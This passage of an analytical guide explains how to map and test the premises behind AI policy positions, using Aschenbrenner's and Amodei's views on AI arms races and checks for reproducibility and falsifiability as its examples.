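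Their similar language about military power can also hide a disagreement. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* sets Amodei's hope for "robust military superiority" beside Aschenbrenner's "decisive" advantage. Amodei presents military superiority as one form of leverage, along with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support the democracies. Aschenbrenner makes a similar offer, but he also thinks the leader might be able to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. That possibility would give the country in second place a far stronger reason to attack first.

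When Aschenbrenner and Amodei agree, an analyst shouldn't count their views as two independent opinions. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, notes that Aschenbrenner is married to Amodei's chief of staff and that his fund owns a large stake in Anthropic. The two men have probably heard each other's arguments many times.

### When the map is finished

A map is ready to use when another analyst can reproduce it, each entry includes what would overturn it, and the author has had a chance to reply.

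To test the first condition, the analyst gives a colleague the same texts, recommendation and rows, but not the marks. If two people fill in twelve rows at random, using the three marks equally often, they will agree on about four, so agreement on five or six means very little. Where the analyst and colleague differ, they should find out whether they disagree about what the author believes or about what the author would do without the belief. This comparison requires a shared format. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) carefully weighs evidence and counterarguments, but it divides its subject into three "identities" instead of separate beliefs, so nobody could compare its results with the table above row by row. FRI made its work easier to check by publishing the participants' forecasts, under aliases, with its analysis code in *adversarial-collab*.

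"New evidence" is too vague for the second condition. The entry for China under "No pause" could read, "Wrong if Aschenbrenner says he would oppose a pause even if China had no AI program." The entry for speed could read, "Wrong if he still rejects regulation after concluding that the change will take ten years." If the analyst can't write such a sentence, the mark should be "unknown".

The best question to ask an author is conditional, such as "If the United States and China could verify a pause, would you support it?" Asking which premises are sincere invites a defensive answer, and most people will say all of them are. An author may also tailor the answer to a conditional question, but that answer is specific enough for later events to contradict. If the author doesn't answer, the analyst should record the question and the date and leave the mark unchanged.

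Even careful readers need this check. The two groups in FRI's study could summarize each other's arguments well. But a commenter under the announcement noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.
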